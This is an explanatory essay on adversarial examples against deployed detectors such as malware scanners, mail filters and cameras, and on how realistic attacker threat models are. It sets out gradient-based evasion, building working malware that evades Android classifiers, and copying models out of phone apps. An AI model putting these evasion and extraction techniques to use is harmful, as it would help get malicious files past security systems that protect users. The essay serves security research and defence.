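# Adversarial examples against deployed detection systems: who could use them, and how realistic the threat is

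## What a deployed detector does and how an adversarial example defeats it

A detector decides whether an input contains something of interest and acts on the answer. For example, a mail service blocks an attachment that carries malware (harmful software), a camera reports a person, or a car reads a speed limit sign. Many detectors use machine learning, which means their developers fit a model to examples with and without the thing of interest instead of writing all the rules by hand. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong but the input still serves that person's purpose, such as running malware or getting an intruder past a camera.

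In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers have produced adversarial examples for more than ten years in nearly every field that uses machine learning. But they know of very few cases in which a real adversary used the mathematical methods from that research to harm a deployed system.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

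Software first converts the input into a list of numbers, x, called features, such as the brightness of each pixel, the value of each byte, or the presence or absence of each word. The model uses x to compute a single number, the score g(x), which should be high for malicious or wanted items and low for everything else. The detector raises an alarm if g(x) is at least a threshold t and otherwise lets the input pass.

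A false positive is an alarm on a harmless input, and a false negative is a harmful input that passes. With a given model, the operator can only trade one error for the other, because raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Most operators keep false positives very low because malicious files are rare, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a mail service scans a million attachments a day and one in a thousand is malicious. A false positive rate of 1% would produce 9,990 false alarms a day against at most 1,000 correct ones. Even at 0.1%, about half of all alarms would be false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued for this reason that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of systems that watch computers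 and networks for break-ins. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same explanation for the cautious thresholds of malware classifiers.

The false positive rate a detector can tolerate depends on how many items it checks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages that ran at two thresholds. For PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, the researchers chose a false positive rate of 0.1%, which produced 2.18 false alerts and 2.48 correct ones a day. For a company that checked only the packages it used, they chose a threshold with a 10% false positive rate in earlier tests, because it caught 90% of malicious packages. The company's engineers still had only 1.24 false alerts a day to review. A service with Gmail's traffic can't tolerate such a high rate, so it needs a higher threshold.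 This helps an attacker a little, because a malicious file's score doesn't have to fall as far for the file to pass.

### Small models in long chains

Volume also limits how much computation each input can get. A lightweight detector has a model small enough to run at low cost on a camera, phone or car, or on very large volumes of traffic. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second, the detector has about 33 milliseconds to process each one, on a chip with little power to spare. In a data centre, the constraint is the cost of computing.

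*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, a Google tool that identifies a file's type from its contents. It reads three blocks of 512 bytes, from the beginning, middle and end of the file. Its parameters take up one megabyte, and it processes a file in 5.77 milliseconds on a single ordinary processor. Gmail and Google Drive apply it to hundreds of billions of files a week. At that speed, scanning 100 billion files a week would occupy about 950 processors full-time. A scanner that took ten seconds per file would need about 1.65 million. Developers of newer tools accept similar limits. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) reports speed tests on a single processor core, on the grounds that a model that needs several can give users a poor experience.

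Small models make mistakes that larger, slower ones would avoid, so operators rarely rely on one alone. According to Nasr and colleagues, Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures, stored patterns of known malware. If nothing matches, Magika and older file-type tools route the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents or Windows programs. Only these scanners look for sophisticated malware, and running all of them on every file would be too slow and expensive. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system in which a small model selects programs to send to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs them and records their behaviour. When one new program in 1,000 is malicious, the sandbox receives about 0.2% of new programs. The last stage is often human review. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),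 a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that collect passwords) that refers uncertain cases to security analysts.

An attacker who evades one model in a chain may therefore gain nothing, because another layer catches the file. But the early models, which use less compute, determine which files reach the later ones. If an early model clears a malicious file, or routes it to a scanner for the wrong file type, the scanner that would have detected it never runs.

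### The smallest change that alters the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned the search for an adversarial example into a minimisation problem. For a detector with one threshold it reads:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) < t

Here x is the original input, δ is the list of changes to its features, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. For images, Szegedy and colleagues measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes and required every pixel to stay within its permitted range. Nasr and colleagues used nearly the same formula for files but measured size as the number of bytes that differ.

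A linear detector shows why a small change can be enough. It computes a score by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding up the results. For example, a detector might use 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and give a malicious item a score 0.4 above the threshold. The attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every feature that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 100 lower it by 0.5, and the item passes with a score 0.1 below the threshold.

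Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out. Their net effect on the score would typically be about 0.05, an eighth of what the attacker needs. Direction therefore matters far more than size, and the attacker can get the direction from the weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the shift in the score equals the size of each move times the average size of a weight times the number of features. An image has many thousands of features, so each can move by an amount too small to notice and the total shift can still be large.

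The example makes the attack easier than it is in practice, because it lets every feature move freely in either direction. A real attacker has to alter a file or a printed sign and accept whatever features result. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, though the paper dates from 2013) points out that an attacker cannot simply remove content from a malicious PDF file and can only add to it. Suppose the features in the example can only go up, and half of the weights are negative. Then only 50 features help the attacker. Raising each by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.25, which leaves the item above the threshold, so the attacker has to raise each by more than 0.08.

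Biggio and colleagues also set a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, which researchers call the perturbation budget, and look for the lowest score within that limit rather than the smallest change that crosses the threshold. They argue that an input that only just crosses is fragile, because the operator can catch it again by adjusting the threshold slightly.

A neural network passes the features through several layers of weighted sums, with simple non-linear functions in between, so the effect of one feature on the score depends on the values of all the others. An attacker therefore can't read these effects off a single list of weights, as with a linear detector, and uses the gradient instead. The gradient has one entry for each feature, which gives the rate at which the score would rise if that feature alone rose slightly. For a linear detector, the gradient is the list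 of weights. For a neural network, it has to be calculated for each input with backpropagation, the same procedure that developers use in training. The attacker then lowers each feature a little if its entry is positive and raises it a little if its entry is negative, recalculates the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the score falls below the threshold or the budget runs out.

A single step along the gradient is often enough to fool a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of the range from white to black, in the directions given by the gradient, and a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the digits. People could still read them. On photographs, a change about the size of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file altered the output of a much larger network. Szegedy and colleagues compared computed changes with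 random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, left digits hardly legible, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced classifiers' accuracy to 0%.

Developers can train a model on correctly labeled adversarial examples. In the digit experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, which is still far too high for a security product. Vassilev and colleagues write that such training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

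The emphasis on small changes comes from images, where a person may look at the result, and it fits malware less well. Nasr and colleagues note that nobody judges a malicious file by its appearance, so an attacker loses nothing by changing 1,000 bytes if the file still does its harm. They still count changed bytes as a rough measure of how hard the attack is and as a way to compare defences.

### What the attacker knows and touches

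To calculate a gradient, the attacker needs the model. Researchers therefore classify attackers by what they know about the system, and later work has built formal attacker models on this basis. A white-box attacker has the deployed model, including its parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training). Vassilev and colleagues define the term more strictly and include the training data, but the parameters are enough to calculate a gradient. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, such as its architecture or the features it uses. A black-box attacker knows neither the parameters nor anything else about the system's internals, and can at most send inputs and observe the results. This attacker can still improve an input step by step using the system's outputs, or design it on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

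The labels "white-box" and "black-box" can mislead. Outsiders can have white-box access to a deployed detector, as they do with Magika, which Google published for anyone to download. Black-box attackers, in turn, usually know something about the system. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, observe that they know at least what task it performs, and from that they can guess the kind of data its developers trained it on. With an image classifier, they also know that the features are pixels.

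This section covers evasion, which means getting a malicious or unwanted input past a detector at the time of use. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants data in the model's training set. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker who controls only 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter useless. This attack is serious, but it requires access to the training data, and we can infer little from it about whether a finished detector will stop an altered file.

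Ordinary errors are easier to confuse with evasion because the result can look the same. The sandbox filter in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* sent 0.09% of harmless programs to the sandbox when they were built with familiar software tools, but 29.9% when they were built with a set of tools absent from its training data. The increase came from a change in the mix of software, not from an attacker. Such changes can also cause a detector to miss malware. In one month of the same research, a model that had not been retrained caught 97.8% of all malware but only 70% of the malware from new families. Someone who writes new malware can benefit from that gap without knowing anything about the model, so a harmful file that gets through is not, by itself, evidence of an adversarial example.

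### From spam filters to neural networks

The subject began with spam. Early filters added up the evidence from individual words, and spammers soon learned to break up suspicious words and insert innocent ones. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described this as a game and showed how to compute the changes that get a message past the filter with the least effort, assuming the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who have to find out about the filter for themselves. From 2005, spammers put their text into pictures, and when filters began to read text in pictures, they covered it with random patterns. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently used gradients to attack neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial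 examples". Many later papers date the field from this work. Biggio and Roli object that this is about a decade too late, and that researchers on neural networks went on to rediscover much that was already familiar from work on spam and malware.

### Can it be done, and would anyone do it?

The formula and the experiments on digits show that models have this weakness, but they leave two questions open for a detector in use. One is whether an attacker with realistic access can defeat the whole system. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that attacks seldom succeeded on the first try, even with thorough knowledge of every component. They also found weaknesses that no test of a single model would reveal, often in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models.

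The other question is whether anyone would choose this method. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer alters a message only if he gains more from getting it through than he loses by changing it. A real attacker can also consider whether another way in would be easier. Evtimov and colleagues judged that much less sophisticated attacks were more likely and just as hard to defend against. Nasr and colleagues accept that computing an adversarial example is rarely the easiest way to an attacker's goal, but they present Gmail's file routing as a case where it was easier than disguising malware in the usual way.

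## How threat models describe the attacker

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and costs. Without one, a claim that a detector is secure means little, because the developer could dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic and a critic could defeat any defence by assuming a stronger attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the threat model as part of the defence.

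### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

Biggio and Roli divide the description of an attacker into four parts: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. An attacker may want to get certain items past a detector that otherwise works normally. They call this an integrity violation, and it includes evasion. Other attackers want to make the system unusable for its legitimate users, or to extract private information about the model or the people who use it. The goal also covers how specific the error has to be. An attacker who wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign needs one particular wrong answer, but any wrong answer will do if the aim is only to make the car miss the stop sign.

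One threat model describes the attacker's knowledge as a list, θ = (D, X, f, w), of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all four. A typical grey-box attacker in this model knows X and f, collects similar data in place of D, and trains a substitute model to estimate w. A black-box attacker has to estimate everything, but still needs some idea of the features. For example, if a malware detector runs programs and monitors their behaviour, an attacker who adds code that never runs will change nothing that the detector measures, and will learn nothing from its outputs.

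Capability covers whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs at the time of use, and which alterations the application allows. The strategy then follows from the other three parts as the solution to an optimisation problem:

maximise A(x′, θ) subject to x′ ∈ Φ(x)

Φ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker can produce, and A is the attacker's estimate, based on θ, of how well an altered version serves the goal.

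This scheme does not include what an attack costs, what happens to an attacker who fails, or whether another method would be easier. Cost-based threat models, such as the early model of spam filtering as a game between spammer and filter, include some of these factors. In a discussion of game theory, Biggio and Roli warn that real attackers may not pursue the objective in a designer's formula, and they suggest comparing the formula with observed attacks.

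The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and also by the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle. For predictive systems, which include detectors, it groups attacks into availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises and supply chain attacks. It lists evasion and black-box evasion separately under integrity violations. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk an operator should accept, because they consider that too dependent on the application.

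The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. This duty does not apply yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

### The standard laboratory model

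Most laboratory work on defences fills in the scheme in the same way. The attacker knows the whole model, receives an input x from the test set, and may change it by no more than a budget ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss L measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label y. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers.

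The budget depends on how researchers measure the size of a change. Three measures, called norms, are common:

- L0 is the number of features that change.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single feature.

If an attacker brightens every pixel of a 100-by-100 greyscale image by 0.03, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the change has an L0 of 10,000, an L2 of 3 and an L∞ of 0.03. If the attacker instead turns nine black pixels white, L0 is 9, L2 is again 3 and L∞ is 1. An L2 budget of 3 therefore permits both changes, while an L∞ budget of 0.03 permits only the first and an L0 budget of 9 permits only the second.

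Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. L∞ is useless there, because a budget below 1 forbids every change and a budget of 1 allows all of them.

According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), full knowledge of the system became the most common assumption about attackers because it allows the strongest attacks, and so the most accurate measurement of a defence. Published code and models made such tests possible. Carlini and colleagues add that random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it.

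The small budget lets researchers count errors without having a person label each altered input, because they can assume that a small enough change leaves the original label correct. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant this setup as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, though the best ones mostly have not.

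Even within these rules, researchers usually cannot feasibly compute the worst permitted change exactly, so they run an attack algorithm and report what it finds. A weak algorithm can make a defence look stronger than it is. By 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their developers had reported.

### When the size of a change matters

A limit on the size of the perturbation makes sense when a person also sees the input and might intervene. For example, a guard may watch the video that a person detector is processing, or a driver may notice a strange road sign. Even then, the person usually has no original to compare it with, so the input only has to look normal.

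Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but produces a large change in every norm. Of two images at the same L2 distance from an original, one can look nearly unchanged and the other badly damaged.

For malware, the limit makes little sense, because nobody judges a malicious file by its appearance. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) applies this reasoning to a detector of domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. The researchers assume an attacker who knows every parameter of the detector, and they set no limit on the size of the change, because ordinary users never see requests for these domains.

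The definition of an adversarial example used in image research persists even where it fits badly. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial text as perceptually indistinguishable from the original. Yet in one of the paper's examples, a plain death threat becomes an offer to send the reader "to heaven today", which any reader can tell apart from the original, though it still conveys the threat.

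The standard threat model assumes that the attacker has the detector's parameters and can make only small changes to the input. Many real attackers don't have the parameters but can make large changes. Robust accuracy may therefore overstate or understate how often a real attacker would fail.

### What the attacker has to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues replace the single budget with five classes of constraint, from the tightest to the loosest:

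- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker receives an input and has to change it so that a person can't tell the result from the original.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will put up with that.
- *Non-suspicious input*: the attacker may present anything that looks real to a person. People banned from an area with face recognition and guards can choose any disguise that the guards take for an ordinary face.
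- *Content-constrained input*: the attacker may build anything that carries the required content or function, such as an advertisement in a spam message or working malicious code.
- *Unconstrained input*: the attacker may present anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. A popular example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues argued that an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

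They also took the best available defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3, and tested it outside that budget. When they altered the background freely but left the digit readable, the defence failed completely. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and repeated this until the model made a mistake. This took a median of six queries and required no access to the parameters, architecture or training data. The result for a small digit classifier is weak evidence about products, but it shows that a defence can score well under a norm budget and still give almost no protection against a crude attacker.

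Threat models also differ in who moves first. If attackers commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and retrain the model on them. If the defender has to release a model first and can't change it, the attacker can take their time searching for its weaknesses. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which both sides keep adapting. The standard laboratory threat model has a single round, and the defender moves first.

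### From numbers back to files

An attacker who knows which features to change still has to produce an object with those features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the numbers a model takes as input, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. An attacker can set each pixel of a digital image directly, but there is generally no procedure for turning a desired list of features back into a working program. They write that only about 40 of the more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years dealt with malware, and that many of those worked only in the feature space.

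The threat model of Pierazzi and colleagues has four constraints. The first is the set of available transformations, which defines what the attacker can add, remove or modify. The altered object must also keep its function, which the attacker can check with automated tests. It must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Finally, it must survive preprocessing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack that added entries to an Android app's list of permissions. The app still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could have removed the additions.

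These constraints produce what they call side-effect features. If φ is the function that calculates features from an object, the altered object z′ has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is everything that came with it. For example, adding one function call to a program may also require new parameters and imported code. Suppose a malicious file scores 0.4 above the threshold and the planned change would lower its score by 0.5. If the side effects raise the score by 0.15, the file stays 0.05 above the threshold and the detector catches it. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and the same added code can have different side effects in two different programs. An attacker who aims well below the threshold has some margin for this.

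Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on a model's numerical features is necessary, but not sufficient, for a successful attack with a real object. This limits an argument that Carlini and colleagues make for norm budgets, which cap the size of an attacker's changes to the input. They accept that these budgets don't match real threats, but consider it almost certain that a model that fails under them will also fail under more realistic threat models. That is plausible for digital images, but a malware detector may fail on a set of feature values that no working program can have.

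Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack that met their own constraints. They cut working pieces of code out of harmless Android apps and inserted them into malicious ones, without removing anything. In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps, the altered malware evaded DREBIN, a linear classifier, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Altering each app took a few minutes on average. They conclude that a service selling such malware is a realistic threat. However, their attacker knew the training data, features, algorithm and parameters, and the detector examined apps without running them. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker with this knowledge can quickly turn changes in an app's numerical features into changes to the software itself, but it doesn't show that an outsider could get that knowledge. Other malware researchers have tested attackers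 with different levels of knowledge.

### How much knowledge to assume

Pierazzi and colleagues justify their all-knowing attacker with Kerckhoffs's principle, a cryptographic principle from 1883. It requires a system to remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as an encryption key.

Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and the attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers generated fresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by comparing observed outputs with expected ones. A model's parameters also make a poor secret by this standard, because retraining takes time and money and every answer the model gives reveals something about the parameters. *Obfuscated Gradients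 Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, which is that the attacker should know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries.

The history of PDF malware detection supports this caution. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector against the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. It succeeded with only 0.025% of malicious files, which they attributed to the model's nonlinear structure. But their attack was suited to linear models, so the low success rate reflected the attack's weakness. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, then used gradients to evade nonlinear models, and Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

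Critics of worst-case threat models reply that such models can misdirect effort. Gilmer and colleagues quote a warning by Huang and colleagues that a threat model can be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker an unrealistic amount of information. For example, a social media site could ban a user at the first attempt to upload a forbidden image, so it may be reasonable to assume that the attacker can make very few queries. Gilmer and colleagues also think an imperfect malware classifier can be useful if its features are hard for attackers to alter. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk that urges researchers to study real systems, Carlini says that someone attacking a malware detector has no access to its features or model and can make almost no queries.

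The two sides also disagree about whether the attacker's computing time matters. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a defence is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one. Evtimov and colleagues take the opposite view of security in general, citing the principle of work factor, under which a designer tries to make attacks take more resources than they are worth. Which view is right depends on how many examples the attacker needs. A burglar who needs one pattern would lose only nine seconds, but a spammer who wants a million different messages would need about 116 days on one machine instead of 12, although renting more machines would shorten both.

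Protection against strong attackers can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, suggests weighting accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs by how often attackers appear. In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. For example, a defence that lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 39 on attacked ones breaks even at that share, because 3 × (1 − p) = 39 × p gives p = 7.1%. Attacks are far rarer than that in a mail service where 0.1% of attachments are malicious. But all errors are equally harmful in this calculation. If missing an attack does 100 times as much damage as an error on an ordinary file, the break-even share falls to about 0.08%.

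Kerckhoffs's principle is the better guide for a developer who wants to know how badly a detector can fail, since the answer remains valid after a leak. But it's a poor way to judge how likely an attack is, because it assumes access that an outsider may be unable to get. The principle also covers only what the attacker knows, so a designer can assume that the attacker has the parameters and still ask whether the attacker can control every pixel.

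### A model inside a system

All these threat models can describe an attack on a single model, but an attacker has to get past a whole product. Evtimov and colleagues argue that the threat model should cover the connections between components. In the systems they examined, some models took their input from other models. If an early model let an invalid input through, later ones received data unlike anything in their training and behaved unpredictably. This unpredictable behavior helps attackers by revealing information about the system.

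The surrounding system can also help the defender. Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, because their attacks seldom succeeded at the first attempt. They also found that physical adversarial objects had an inconsistent effect on video. In some frames the model's output was close to what the attacker wanted, and in others the effect disappeared. If a printed pattern hid a person from a detector in 90% of frames, and the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden for all 30 frames in one second would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The real chance would be higher because neighbouring frames resemble each other, and higher still if the system needed several detections before it raised an alarm. Even so, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames can succeed much less often against the whole system.

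Evtimov and colleagues accept that secrets leak and want systems that stay secure when the model is public. But they also see merit in secrecy, because publishing a neural network gives attackers its gradient, the most efficient means of finding adversarial examples. The designers they observed preferred to keep their systems secret. Known weaknesses also persisted for long periods in some products, because the old model had to keep running beside its replacement until the new one had processed enough data.

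### The same model in a shop camera and a mail filter

The two detectors in this example and the entries below are invented. Two developers download the same small, public image model and retrain its last layer. One uses it in a shop camera that raises an alarm if a person appears after closing time. The other uses it in a mail filter that blocks pictures imitating a bank's payment notices.

| | Shop camera | Mail filter |
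|---|---|---|
| Goal | Enter at night without an alarm | Get fake payment notices to customers |
| Success | No alarm during the whole visit | Delivery of a small share of the messages |
| Knowledge | The public model, but not the retrained layer or threshold | The same |
| Answers from the detector | None before the break-in | One per test message sent to the attacker's own account |
| Available changes | Clothing, carried objects and route | Every pixel, the text and the sender |
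| What must be preserved | Freedom to move and carry goods | A notice that the customer believes |
| Preprocessing to survive | Distance, angle, lighting and video compression | Resizing and image compression |
| People who look | Passers-by, and perhaps a guard | The customer, who has never seen the original picture |
| Cost of failure | Possible arrest | A blocked account |
| Repetition | One or a few attempts | Thousands of messages, from which the operator can learn |
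| Easier methods | Cover the camera, or steal during the day | Put the request in plain text |

The burglar and the email sender are both grey-box attackers with the same knowledge, and a white-box test of the shared model with an L∞ budget would give both developers about the same robust accuracy. For the camera, the test overstates the attacker's control, because the burglar can't set individual pixels and has to fool the detector for minutes. For the mail filter, it understates how much the attacker can change the image, because the sender can design a new picture from scratch. The sender can also try the picture on a test account and loses little if the filter blocks it.

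A single entry can reverse this comparison. If the shop's camera is an ordinary retail product, the burglar can buy one, set it up at home and spend weeks testing as many patterns as they want. A failed test has no consequences until the night of the break-in.

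## Surveys and measurements of the access attackers can get

The burglar and the email sender are invented examples, but researchers can measure how much an outsider could learn about real detectors. They can survey the people who build machine-learning systems, or take products apart and look for the models inside.

### What practitioners report

Early industry surveys measured preparedness. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations in 11 industries and found that only six were ready to assign staff to making their models robust (cited in Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*). *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Neither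 figure measures how many of these organisations had a model that an outsider could reach. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need robust models yet. For example, they consider a model that never handles customer input a less likely target.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry whether third parties could get the training data, the model's parameters and its outputs, and how many queries a third party could make during the whole time the model was available. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and respondents with several projects answered for one of them.

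Only 7.7% of respondents said that the model was publicly accessible, and 75.5% said that it was not accessible. White-box evasion requires both the model and a way to submit inputs, and 4.1% of respondents (about 11 people) described a system that offered both. Another 34.6% described a system that met the conditions for black-box evasion. The most common arrangement (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but nothing else. A further 25.1% gave no access. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on a transfer attack.

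Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including evasion and model stealing. They found some systems that met the assumptions of each kind, but concluded that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. The number of queries is a good example:

| Queries open to a third party | Share of respondents | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
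|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

The attacks in most of the evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few systems set their limit in that range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could run against about 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100 could run against about 29%. An attack that needs only a handful could run against up to 44%. So for an attacker facing a random system from this sample, whether the system accepts queries at all matters most, and a more efficient attack helps much less unless it needs very few queries.

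Respondents' knowledge of security had no statistically significant correlation with the access they gave. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model, application or industry may matter more. If so, a company whose engineers know about adversarial examples doesn't necessarily restrict access to its model.

These percentages describe AI systems in general, and only 13.7% of respondents worked in cybersecurity. Just over half had models in production. The reported margin of error of about 6 percentage points assumes a random sample, but the respondents chose to take part. Most worked in Europe or North America. I therefore put more weight on the large gap between white-box and black-box access than on either exact figure.

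The survey also records only the access that respondents know about. For example, a developer who ships an encrypted model in a phone app could mistakenly answer that nobody outside the company can get it.

### Models inside phone apps

An app that runs a model without an internet connection has to store the model's parameters on the phone, where anyone who installs the app can look for them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained models. In 602 of these apps (41%), the models had no encryption.

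Encryption offers limited protection because the app has to decrypt the model in memory before running it. Sun and colleagues selected 82 apps that appeared to have encrypted models, triggered the model in 29, and copied it from memory in 18 (62% of the 29, although the paper gives 66%). They deliberately used simple methods available to a knowledgeable but not extremely skilled attacker. The success rate covers only the apps in which they could trigger the model. Many of the others failed for mundane reasons, such as requiring a local phone number or bank account.

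The same 18 models appeared in 347 apps. Adding the 602 apps without encryption gives 949 of the 1,468 apps with models, or nearly two thirds. Model reuse matters most for liveness detection, which 872 of the apps used to check that a live person was in front of the camera and not, for example, a photograph. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so somebody who extracted it from one would have it for all of them.

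Many of the other models would be of little use to an attacker. Of the 15 extracted models that Sun and colleagues describe individually, two checked liveness and one classified malware, while most of the rest tracked faces or applied photo filters. The share of apps that expose a model therefore overstates the share that expose a security-relevant detector. The malware classifier's developer had left the model unencrypted and instead encrypted its list of more than a thousand features, which the researchers also recovered.

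Later work made extracted models easier to use. Phone versions of models usually lack the software needed to calculate the gradients used in white-box attacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a tool called REOM that converts these models back into a form that supports gradients. It worked for 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. White-box attacks on the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for black-box attacks. These are success rates against the models alone, and an app may have other checks.

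Copying a model from files or memory also seems more practical than inferring it from side effects of its computation, such as power use, timing or memory traffic. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, tried to reproduce published extraction attacks. They succeeded with three of the four that read models from apps or memory, but only two of the 14 that used side effects. No code was public for 11 of those 14, so the low count partly reflects how researchers publish. But when Nayan and colleagues applied research projects to real-world models, the results were sometimes worse than the original papers reported, and an attacker might have the same trouble.

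Developers could run the model in a protected area of the processor that other software can't read. But Sun and colleagues point out that code in this area can't easily use the phone's graphics chip, and more than half of the apps they studied used that chip to speed up the model.

### Models inside the operating system

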